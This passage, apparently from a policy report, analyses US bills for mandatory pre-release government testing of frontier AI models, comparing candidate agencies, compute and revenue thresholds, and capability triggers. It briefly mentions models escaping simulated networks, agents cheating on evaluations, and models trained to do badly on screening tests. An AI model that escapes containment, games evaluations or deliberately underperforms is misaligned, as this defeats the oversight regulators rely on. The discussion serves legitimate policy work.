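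The FRONTIER Act's orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly work with them, and would cover models that those parties later train on the banned model's outputs. The orders would not bind anyone else who had already downloaded the model's weights, so early testing is more important when a developer publishes them.

Prior tests would also help the secretary decide when to end an order. If testers had measured before the incident how often a model escaped from a simulated network, they could repeat the test after the repair and compare the rates. Without the earlier result, the secretary would have to judge whether the model was safe largely from the developer's account of what it had changed.

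The shutdown mechanism needs testing too. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain one, and the department would verify compliance after an order. The bill does not require a drill beforehand, although the department could require one by regulation. Without a drill, a company might learn during an emergency that a copy of the model was still running on a customer's servers.

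## Which agency should do the testing

A government tester needs people who understand AI models, access to classified weapons information, and enough independence to report unfavorable results. No federal agency now has all three. Among the sponsors of the testing bills, Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, Gottheimer chose the NSA, and Romney's group chose the Commerce Department.

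### The four options of 2024

Romney and his colleagues considered several options before settling on the Commerce Department. Their April 2024 framework, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed, lists Commerce, the Energy Department, a new agency and an interagency body modeled on CFIUS. Commerce had NIST to develop tests, and its Bureau of Industry and Security already enforced export controls. Energy had supercomputers and long experience with classified information. The case for a new agency was that the risks of frontier models "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions".

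Under any of these options, the senators wanted AI engineers to work with specialists in nuclear, chemical, biological and computer security, whom other agencies could lend. The framework did not propose placing the work in the NSA or the Department of Homeland Security, although later bills relied on both.

The budgets in this table cover whole agencies, and most of the money pays for other work.

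| | Energy | Commerce | NSA | Homeland Security | New regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $50 billion | CAISI, $10 million; export bureau, $191 million in 2025 | Secret | About $2.6 billion for its cybersecurity agency | None yet |
| Technical staff | Weapons scientists, computing experts | A small team of AI testers | Hackers, codebreakers | Network defenders | Would have to recruit |
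| Classified facilities | Extensive | Limited; CAISI's own tests are unclassified | Extensive | Some | Would have to build or borrow |
| Computing power | Large supercomputers | Little of its own | Short of chips on classified networks | Little for this purpose | Would have to buy |
| Frontier models tested | Nuclear tests of Claude | More than 40 evaluations | Mythos, for its own cyber operations | None publicly known | None |
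| Power over AI developers | Little | Export controls | Little | Little | Whatever Congress grants |
| Political independence | Low | Low | Low | Low | Could have members with fixed terms |
| Conflict of interest | Promotes AI research | Promotes American AI | Uses models for hacking | Relies on companies' cooperation | Might depend on industry fees |

### The Energy Department and its laboratories

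The best argument for the Energy Department is that it employs the people who design nuclear weapons, so its testers already know the secrets needed to judge a model's advice about warheads.

The Department of Energy has done some of this work. In 2024 its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear stockpile, tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment. NNSA and Anthropic then developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, to flag dangerous questions about nuclear technology. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests. This work covered only nuclear risks, so it shows little about how the department would handle pathogens or autonomous hacking. Sandia National Laboratories also has a project that evaluates AI in simulations of energy infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's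 *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*.

The department also has computing power. NNSA (2026) announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which will use Nvidia's chips. Testing a model takes far less computing than training one, but the laboratories bought their machines for other purposes, so testers would have to compete with weapons simulations for time.

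The main argument against having the Department of Energy do the testing is that it is one of the government's biggest promoters of AI. It leads the Genesis Mission, a program begun in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The department's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page updated since then, says the mission's purpose is to secure "technological leadership in the age of artificial intelligence". *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) puts the mission's cost at $5 billion, while S. 2938, the bill that would make Energy the tester, provides no money.

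The laboratories do this work with companies whose models they might have to test. According to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, Oak Ridge researchers connected Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves code, to the Frontier supercomputer through an early-access program. A laboratory that wants early access to Google's next system might hesitate to call a Google model dangerous.

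Congress has dealt before with an agency that both promoted and regulated a technology. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed reactors, and critics accused it of neglecting safety to help the industry grow. In 1974, Congress gave the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The research and weapons work went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department three years later. S. 2938 would combine promotion and oversight of AI in the Energy Department, though its program could not refuse a license.

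The weapons laboratories offer a useful model of technical independence. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore review each other's warhead work, and each year the laboratory directors report to the secretaries of energy and defense on whether the stockpile is safe and reliable. Two laboratories could test the same AI model separately and compare results. But the government owns its warheads, has data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and changes the designs slowly, whereas an AI developer owns the model, holds the training records, and can release a new version within weeks.

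### CAISI and the rest of Commerce

CAISI has more known experience with frontier models than any other federal office. NIST reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the bills written earlier this year use the old name.

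Testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, takes skills that a weapons laboratory may lack. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) that testers used to look only at an agent's final result, such as a flight booking, so they could miss a serious mistake it made on the way. CAISI has published research on agents that cheat on evaluations, which can make a good score misleading.

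CAISI is short of money and poorly protected from politics. The Associated Press puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, puts its operating budget at $15 million. If a tester cost $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, $10 million would cover 40 testers and leave nothing for computers. FedScoop reported that Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the House Science Committee's senior Democrat, would have supported Obernolte's proposal to raise the budget to $100 million.

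The administration fired one CAISI director within days of hiring him in April 2026. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials under science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to a report relayed by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring CAISI more influence and money, while others feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry.

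The Associated Press found that the center has also stopped publishing its research. In June, Sen. Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing test results. But its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. If the center published results only for Chinese models, the public could not tell whether those or American models were safer.

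Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relays a report that the White House has asked both companies to withhold their newest models from a British institute until American officials have tested them. The report quotes an administration official who called this the policy for every new frontier model and said the reason was to secure American systems first. The institute could once have provided a second opinion. It would still get the models eventually, though perhaps too late to influence a release.

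CAISI has its own conflict between promoting AI and overseeing it. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed supporting "the diffusion and adoption of AI" first among the center's focus areas. NIST says the center's duties now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That duty would make it awkward for the center to say publicly that an American model was unsafe.

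Contractors can help a small office do more testing, but they bring conflicts of interest. Scale AI worked with CAISI to develop DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and that the best reached roughly 67 percent. Even when models recognized a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. But Meta, which builds frontier models, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025, so a regulator would need to know who could see the questions.

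Other parts of Commerce could help. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST program that will grade models on data their developers have not seen. The Bureau of Industry and Security has investigators, lawyers and the power to deny export licenses. The June order that led Anthropic to disable Mythos and Fable showed how powerful export controls can be. But the bureau has no known record of testing models, and its controls apply to foreign access, not to sales to Americans.

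The strongest argument for Commerce is that one secretary could direct both the testers and the people who enforce the rules. But that secretary's main job is to help American business. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by giving CAISI's director a fixed term and requiring the office to publish unclassified results on a set schedule.

### The NSA and the Defense Department

The NSA, part of the Defense Department, has hackers who know which software flaws matter and classified networks to test them on. Its staffing and budget are secret. Under the June executive order, it already decides which models are strong enough to qualify for voluntary testing.

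It is unclear how much testing the NSA has done for that program. Deputy director Tim Kosiba said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), but he did not say whether any company had provided an unreleased one. The White House had told developers that the program would exclude models with downloadable weights. The administration finished the program's framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

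Even the NSA is short of computing power. The Next Web reported that spy agencies lacked enough advanced chips on their classified networks to fully install or test the latest AI tools. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) describes a secret request for money to buy more. Testers would struggle to finish a 30-day review if they had to wait for chips.

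The strongest objection to having the NSA do the testing is that it wants to use these models itself. It has been testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. One former senior official said that cutting off the agency's access would have been "unilateral disarmament", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This interest could bias a review. The NSA might go easy on a company whose tools it needs, or it might recommend keeping a powerful hacking model from the public while using it in secret.

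The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen limits on some military uses of its models, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. If a Defense Department agency could also hold up Anthropic's releases, the company could reasonably fear that the department would use a safety review as leverage in a contract dispute.

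ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, opposes putting the tester in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. It argues that rules limiting spying on Americans would make it difficult for such an agency to work with American AI companies. These rules would matter less if the agency tested a copy of the model than if it requested customer conversations or training data, which could contain private information about Americans. A bill could give the NSA access only to the model itself, but its testers would then know less about how the model acquired its knowledge.

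### Homeland Security

The department's candidate would be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises hospitals, water systems and power companies on defending their networks. CISA could warn them about a model's hacking ability faster than a weapons laboratory could. It lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and ended the year with roughly 2,400 people. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for it for fiscal 2027, some $77 million above the current level, according to MeriTalk.

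At least $5 million of that would pay for using AI to find security weaknesses, mainly to help civilian agencies protect their own systems. This experience is useful, but testing whether an unreleased model could attack other people's systems is a different task. CISA also has little expertise in pathogens or chemical weapons. It has been politically vulnerable because many Republicans accused it of censorship over its earlier work on election disinformation. Lieu's Kill Switch Act would use CISA to shut down a model after an incident, a job that depends more on the agency's contacts than on a testing laboratory.

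### A new regulator

A new agency would have one job and would not also have to promote AI or use it to spy. It would create "a locus of AI expertise and institutional memory", according to *Options for an AI Governance Entity* (2023), a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which studies technology competition. S. 2938 also leaves this option open. MIRI notes that the energy secretary's plan for Congress could recommend a new agency.

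Giving an agency a single mission does not guarantee its independence from industry, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air travel in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. The agency still relied on Boeing's employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, because they knew the plane best. A new AI regulator would face the same difficulty with a smaller pool of experts. It would also lack the FAA's decades of accident investigations, from which inspectors learn what tends to go wrong.

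An AI regulator could pay for expertise the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for drug approval. Drug companies run the clinical trials and the FDA reviews the data. Since 1992 the companies have also paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to review deadlines. ControlAI proposes similar fees for an AI regulator. Fees would make the regulator less dependent on Congress for money, but it may want to please the companies that fund it.

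The comparison with drugs fails in other ways. A pill's chemical formula stays the same after approval, while a developer may change its model every month. Drug trials mostly measure harm to patients who agreed to take the drug, but an attacker could use a model to harm people who have never used it.

Congress would also have to decide how to protect the regulator from the White House. The FDA belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary overruled it in 2011 when it wanted to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three can come from one party. Trump still fired one of its Democratic members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, so a commission may offer less protection than it appears to.

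The strongest argument against a new agency is delay. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, points out that Congress would have to define the agency's jurisdiction and might have to move work from existing agencies, such as the FDA, which already regulates AI in medical devices. Writing the first rules could also take years, as it did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An AI regulator could start faster if Congress transferred CAISI's staff to it, but it would need help from the laboratories or the NSA until it had enough people and secure facilities.

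### The agency and the committee

Congress sends each bill to committees according to its subject, and the agency a bill names is often part of that subject. These are the committees that usually oversee each candidate:

| Agency | Senate committee | House committee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and NIST | Commerce | Science | H.R. 9363, to write CAISI into law |
| Export-control bureau | Banking | Foreign Affairs | None of the main testing bills |
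| Energy Department | Energy and Natural Resources | Energy and Commerce; Science | Department of Energy AI Act of 2024 |
| NSA | Intelligence; Armed Services | Intelligence; Armed Services | American AI Security Act |
| CISA | Homeland Security | Homeland Security | AI Kill Switch Act |

The committee that gets a bill can rewrite it or leave it alone, and its members usually know their own agencies best. Sen. Joe Manchin, who introduced the Department of Energy AI Act, chaired the Senate energy committee. The 2024 framework letter cites two September 2023 hearings that followed the same pattern. The energy committee heard from a scientist at Argonne, an Energy Department laboratory, while a homeland security subcommittee heard testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond to dangerous models.

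Which committee gets a bill depends on the bill's other subjects as well as the agency it names. S. 2938 would put the testers in the Energy Department, but the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, probably because most of it regulates companies that sell AI. MeriTalk reports that the House sent Gottheimer's bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee as well as the Intelligence Committee. A sponsor who wanted only one committee involved would have to assign both the rules and the tests to agencies that committee oversees, which may not be the best division of the work.

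Separate appropriations subcommittees set the agencies' funding each year. The subcommittee that funds CAISI also funds NASA and the Justice Department, and a classified testing program at the NSA would depend on the defense subcommittee for its funding.

### Dividing the work

Congress could also have different officials do the testing and make the decision. CFIUS, the model for the framework's interagency option, works this way. The Treasury Department chairs the committee, intelligence officials write a classified assessment of the threat in each deal, and the member agencies decide together what to recommend. The president can then block the purchase. But CFIUS handles only a few hundred filings a year, and companies change owners less often than AI models change.

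The government has tried voluntary joint testing of AI by several agencies. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, formed a task force with the Energy Department's laboratories, the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health to test models for national security risks. No statute required the members to take part, so any of them could stop.

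Gottheimer's bill comes closest to dividing the mandate, because Commerce would write the rules and the NSA would run the tests. But release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so the NSA would also largely decide what gets released. The TEST AI Act would have NIST share the Energy Department's testbeds, including classified ones, but it provides no regulator to act on the results. In Romney's bill, a Commerce office would make the decision with staff on loan from the NSA, Energy and six other agencies, but developers would run the tests.

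Combining these designs would give a civilian regulator the final decision and leave the secret tests to specialists. Suppose a Commerce regulator sends a new model to Los Alamos. Scientists there ask it 50 classified questions about weapon design, and it answers nine correctly, while the company's previous model answered one. They send the details to a few Commerce officials with clearances. The company receives an unclassified notice that its model gives accurate help with one stage of weapon design. The company adds a filter for that topic, the laboratory repeats the questions, and the model now answers only one correctly. Commerce allows the release and publishes a notice that it required a change.

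The regulator would still need some experts of its own with security clearances, because without them it could only repeat the laboratory's conclusion. A company that challenged the decision could ask a judge to examine the secret evidence in private. If Commerce had 60 days to decide and Los Alamos put its weapons work ahead of the test, the results might arrive only two days before the deadline. The law could prevent that delay by giving the laboratory its own deadline and paying it for each test.

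## Which models and developers the bills cover

Any testing agency's workload will depend on how many models the law covers. A low threshold would fill the agency's schedule with small projects, while a high one would let a dangerous model reach the public without required testing.

The bills use four kinds of coverage trigger. Most use training compute. Some use a financial measure, either what the computing cost, what the company earns or what it spends on AI. The Sanders–Casar ban depends on what a system can do, and the Thune–Klobuchar bill's duties depended on how an organization used it. Many bills combine triggers, so coverage often depends on whether a developer has to meet all of them or just one.

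| Bill | Compute or its cost | Money | Other conditions | Who can change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (Romney) | More than 10^26 operations | None | General-purpose, or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber outputs; accessible in the US | Congress, after advice from Commerce |
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | More than 10^26 operations | None | None | Energy secretary proposes, Congress approves |
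| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Two higher tiers, based on revenue and AI spending over 36 months | General-purpose | Commerce under secretary, upward only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing worth more than $100 million | At least $500 million from the system in the previous year | Offered to others through a hosted service or similar | Homeland Security, every year |
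| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 operations for the pause | None in the sponsors' summary | Capability test for the superintelligence ban | Not described in the sponsors' summary |

The summary from Sanders and Casar also leaves out the 10^25 figure and refers only to "advanced AI development".

### Where 10^26 came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report on their most powerful models. The order told the Commerce Department to define which models counted, and set 10^26 as the threshold until the department did so. No publicly known model had reached it at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth as many.

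Romney's bill had already adopted the order's stopgap number when Trump revoked the order. The bill also borrowed the order's description of a large data center, including network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

S. 5616 covers models that meet three conditions. A model must exceed 10^26 operations, be accessible to users in the United States, and be either a broadly capable general-purpose model or one designed to produce outputs on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.

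The alternative for specialized models has limited use because few of them come near 10^26 operations. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, was trained with about 10^24. Biden's order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which ESM3 would have exceeded. Romney's bill dropped that lower threshold, so ESM3 would need about a hundred times more compute to be covered.

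The FRONTIER Act covers only foundation models, so it would exempt a specialized biology model of any size unless the model could also be adapted to a wide range of tasks. S. 2938 covers every kind of AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, which could one day include a weather model with no plausible use in a weapon.

### Models above the threshold now

Developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 used several times 10^26 operations, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is probably above the threshold as well. The largest laboratories' 2026 flagships probably are too, but outsiders have to infer this from how many chips a company owns and how long it used them. Such estimates can easily be off by a factor of two or more.

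Newer models do not always use more training compute than older ones. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less than GPT-4.5, although it was stronger on most tests. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning, which at that point required much less compute than the initial training.

The government would depend on each developer's own count of the compute behind its models. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would register their names, offices, major owners and contacts, but not this figure. A company that calculated 9.5 × 10^25 operations could conclude that it had no duties and never contact the department.

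### Which operations count

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come after the base run, the main stage of training. Suppose the base run takes 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes another 3 × 10^25. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, exceeds a threshold of 10^26, but the base run alone does not.

The FRONTIER Act would count the total compute used in the first training run and later stages. Its wording closely follows California's 2025 law on frontier models. Romney's bill refers to a "total quantity of compute power", which probably has the same effect. S. 2938 covers a system "trained using" more than 10^26 operations and does not mention later stages, so a developer could argue that only the first run counts.

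S. 2938 also defines computing power to include the resources for deploying and running a model. But the threshold applies only to computing used for training, so the operations a model performs for its customers probably don't count. A developer could stay under 10^26 operations in training and let the model use far more computing on each answer, which often allows it to solve harder problems.

None of these three definitions specifies whether operations used to generate training data count toward the threshold. A developer might use a large model to write millions of worked solutions, then train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. If only the smaller model's training counts, that model could gain much of the larger one's ability and stay below the threshold.

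The FRONTIER Act doesn't clearly specify whether a developer that builds on another company's model is responsible for the training that company did. Suppose a start-up downloads a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The result appears to be a frontier model under the bill, which counts training that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", but the start-up performed less than a fifth of the operations.

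Romney's bill would go further and treat anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as its developer. A graduate student who downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it on a single chip would have to follow federal cybersecurity standards for its weights, even though anyone could download the original. The student would also have to put the new version through the federal test before sharing it.

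### Better methods shrink a fixed number

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / r^t after t years.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
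| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the threefold rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in two years with 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about a ninth of the 10^26 threshold. At the sixfold rate, it would need only 2.8 × 10^24, which is below even the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10^25.

The best-known estimate is close to the middle row. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an improvement of about 2.8-fold a year. The margin of error ran from a halving every 14 months (1.8-fold a year) to one every five months (5.3-fold a year). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the pace had risen to about fourfold a year.

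The margin of error doesn't capture all the uncertainty in these rates. Ho and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text, which is not the same as how well it plans a cyberattack. Their data also predate most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning, so the true rate could be faster. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2025 that many past improvements had helped large models much more than small ones. If so, the bottom row probably exaggerates how quickly a very small training run could catch up.

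Compute is still useful as a first screen, because 10^26 operations cost enough that almost no university or ordinary business will reach the threshold by accident. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more of the biggest models each year. It is more likely to miss efficient developers a year or two behind the leaders.

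### Cost, revenue and spending

The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at current American cloud prices, as determined by the homeland security secretary. The bill would treat a company that owns its chips as if it had rented them, so the company could not use cheap electricity or creative accounting to stay under the threshold.

Suppose an advanced chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100. That is 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25, a little below the 10^26 line. If new chips halved the price of an operation, the same $100 million would buy 1.44 × 10^26, and the bill would be looser than the compute bills even though its text had not changed. Better methods would also make each operation more valuable.

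The act refers to computing used in developing a system, which could include failed runs and experiments as well as the final training. The difference could be large, since Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than the final training runs of its released models.

The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A model released in March 2027 would have no 2026 revenue, so even if it earned $3 billion by December, its operator might not come under the bill until January 2028. By then, the company could already be replacing the model. The department could avoid this delay by treating successive models as one product or by changing the definition.

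The revenue test could also cover companies that did not build a model. The act applies to operators of systems that incorporate someone else's model, so a software company that earned $600 million from an assistant built on a covered model could need its own way to shut the assistant down.

The FRONTIER Act would impose some duties on any company above the compute threshold and more on larger companies. The large tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, both measured over 36 months. The very large tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Officials would recalculate these totals on the first day of every month.

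The bill counts revenue from any business, so a profitable retailer that trained a frontier model would pass the revenue tests on its retail sales alone, while a research company with no products would fail them. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, so it could spend $20 billion on a model and stay in the lowest tier.

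Anthropic's June 2026 framework would close that gap. According to Baker Botts, it would apply to a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million *or* its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Congress could change the FRONTIER Act similarly by replacing "both" with "either", but the bill's low revenue threshold of $50 million would then bring in some companies that spend little on AI.

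The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates along with the developer's own, but it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary" and omits direct control. Under a literal reading, a parent company with $60 billion in revenue that directly owned an AI laboratory might not be the laboratory's affiliate. A court would probably reject that reading, but the Kill Switch Act avoids the problem by covering any entity that controls another or shares its owner.

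### Three developers

Suppose three companies train general-purpose models for American customers. The first is a large AI company, the second is a start-up in its first year with many investors but few customers, and the third is a rich software firm that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations. The computing costs below are based on the $2 chip and include only the final training run.

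| | AI giant | Start-up | Rich software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Cost of that computing | $278 million | $208 million | $56 million |
| Company revenue, past 36 months | $60 billion | $30 million | $90 billion |
| AI spending, past 36 months | $40 billion | $1.2 billion | $12 billion |
| Revenue from the model last year | $8 billion | $30 million | $2 billion |
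| S. 5616 | Must take the federal test | Must take the federal test | No duties |
| S. 2938 | Must join the testing program | Must join the testing program | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act | All duties, including an IVO | Model and incident reports | No duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Must maintain a shutdown mechanism | Exempt because of revenue | Exempt unless experiments count |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Subject to the pause | Subject to the pause | Subject to the pause |

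The bills differ most in how they treat the start-up. Romney's bill states that new rules should not "bar new entrants", but it would give the start-up the same duties as the large company. Under S. 2938, if the start-up refused to take part for 30 days, the minimum fine would equal all the revenue it has ever earned.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the start-up would have to publish a report when it released the model and tell Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it would not need a safety framework or an auditor. The government could still stop its model, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the emergency power as applying to any "frontier developer's" model.

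The start-up would lose its exemption from the higher tiers soon after it found customers. If the bill had been in force for two years and the company's 36-month revenue reached $52 million on June 1, it would become a large developer that day and have until August 30 to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register.

The rich firm's exemption is the hardest to defend. The firm can afford any test, but four of the five bills do not cover its model. The start-up's model used 3.75 times as much compute. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a research lead of about 14 months would let the rich firm sell an equally capable model with no duty to test it.

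Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover the rich firm, but also many others. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above that threshold pose systemic risk, but it does not stop companies from developing them, as the Sanders–Casar pause would.

### Who can move the line

Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, including one not based on compute. The definition would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, so even a technical change would usually need 60 votes in the Senate.

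Romney's bill would leave even more to Congress. At least every two years, the commerce secretary would recommend any changes needed to reflect what models could do in the five risk areas, but Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to adopt them. Neither process is likely to update a threshold fast enough, since it can lose two-thirds of its meaning in a year.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce under secretary raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The under secretary would review them at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The sponsors' summary calls the bill's rulemaking authority "narrow", and the bar on lowering thresholds would protect small developers from a regulator who wanted to expand the bill's coverage.

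The restriction conflicts with the bill's instructions. The under secretary must choose the threshold that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If those advances make a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the under secretary would need to lower the threshold to follow that instruction, but cannot. Only Congress could reverse a mistaken increase. An under secretary who raised the threshold to 10^27 in 2029 could not restore 10^26 in 2030, even if a model below the new threshold had caused a disaster.

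The case for raising the threshold is reasonable, since ordinary companies may eventually be able to afford training models with 10^26 operations. But the progress that makes those models cheaper can also make them more capable. A regulator could address both by raising the threshold for most models and lowering it for kinds that tests have shown to be dangerous.

The Kill Switch Act gives the government the most freedom to decide which companies and systems are covered. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of both within 90 days of enactment and then annually, and the bill does not limit it to raising thresholds. It would consider the burden on small businesses, how developers make their weights available, and the need to cover work that advances dangerous capabilities. The bill's one fixed exemption is for companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial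 use. Developers would find it harder to plan under this bill because a model exempt one year could need a shutdown mechanism the next.

### Testing to decide who must be tested

A capability trigger applies a law to models based on the dangerous things they can do, so a developer cannot avoid it by training a more efficient model with less compute. But someone has to measure a model's capabilities before anyone knows whether the law applies. If a law covered every model that raised people's scores on a pathogen exercise by 10 points, a small developer would have to run the exercise just to learn that its model was exempt. A developer that tested carelessly might wrongly conclude that its model was exempt.

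The voluntary program in Trump's June 2026 executive order avoids part of this problem because developers ask for the assessment themselves. A mandate would also have to find developers that would not ask for one.

The Sanders–Casar ban is harder to apply because its definition covers intelligence in general. Officials would need a list of domains and a group of people for comparison to decide whether a system exceeds people "across most domains", the phrase Common Dreams quotes. A model that did better than the average adult on 80 of 100 tasks, but better than specialists on only 30, would be superintelligence by the first comparison and not by the second. Developers would need to know which comparison applied before training, because a violation could lead to prison.

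Congress could use compute as a simple first screen and capability as the second. Suppose 60 new models a year are trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers run automated tests that take a few days, and 12 models score high enough to need a full government evaluation. The other 48 go on sale without further delay. Testing a small random sample of models below 10^25 would show whether the compute screen was missing any that need a full evaluation.

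Officials would have to keep some of the automated questions secret and change them often, so developers could not train a model to do badly on them. The first step would also need to cover models that have changed substantially since their original test.

### Outside testers, open weights and foreign developers

Read literally, the definitions of deployment in S. 2938 and S. 5616 could include giving an outside laboratory access to an unfinished model for safety tests. On that reading, Romney's S. 5616 would require the developer to complete the federal test before another tester could examine the model. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model.

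All three bills cover the publication of a model's weights. The FRONTIER Act also treats a later release of weights as a substantial modification, so a company that sold online access to a model and later published its weights would have to issue a second report.

The Kill Switch Act is a poor fit for open models. It covers companies that make a system available through a programming interface, a hosted service or similar means, and offering a free download may not count. The act could cover a cloud company that earned $500 million from running the same model for customers, but that company's shutdown mechanism would not reach copies on other companies' computers.

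Foreign developers could meet the definitions if they served American customers. Romney's bill is the most explicit, since it requires only that users in the United States can reach the model. The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce, and S. 2938 has a similar condition. But a Chinese company with no American staff or property could ignore a fine, and the government would have to pressure the American companies that hosted its model instead.

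Many foreign models may also be too small to be covered. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V3, an open model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. V3 falls below the compute or cost threshold of every bill in the first table, including the Sanders–Casar bill. CAISI could still test a model that small, but these bills would not require the developer to fix any problems the tests found.

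## Constitutional limits on testing before release

No court has ruled on a federal law that makes companies submit AI models for testing before release, because Congress has never passed one. Lawyers must reason from cases about encryption software, film censorship, pesticide data and hotel registers, along with a few early rulings on AI. Even a mandate that covered only a handful of developers would probably be challenged in court. xAI has already sued California over a much milder disclosure law.

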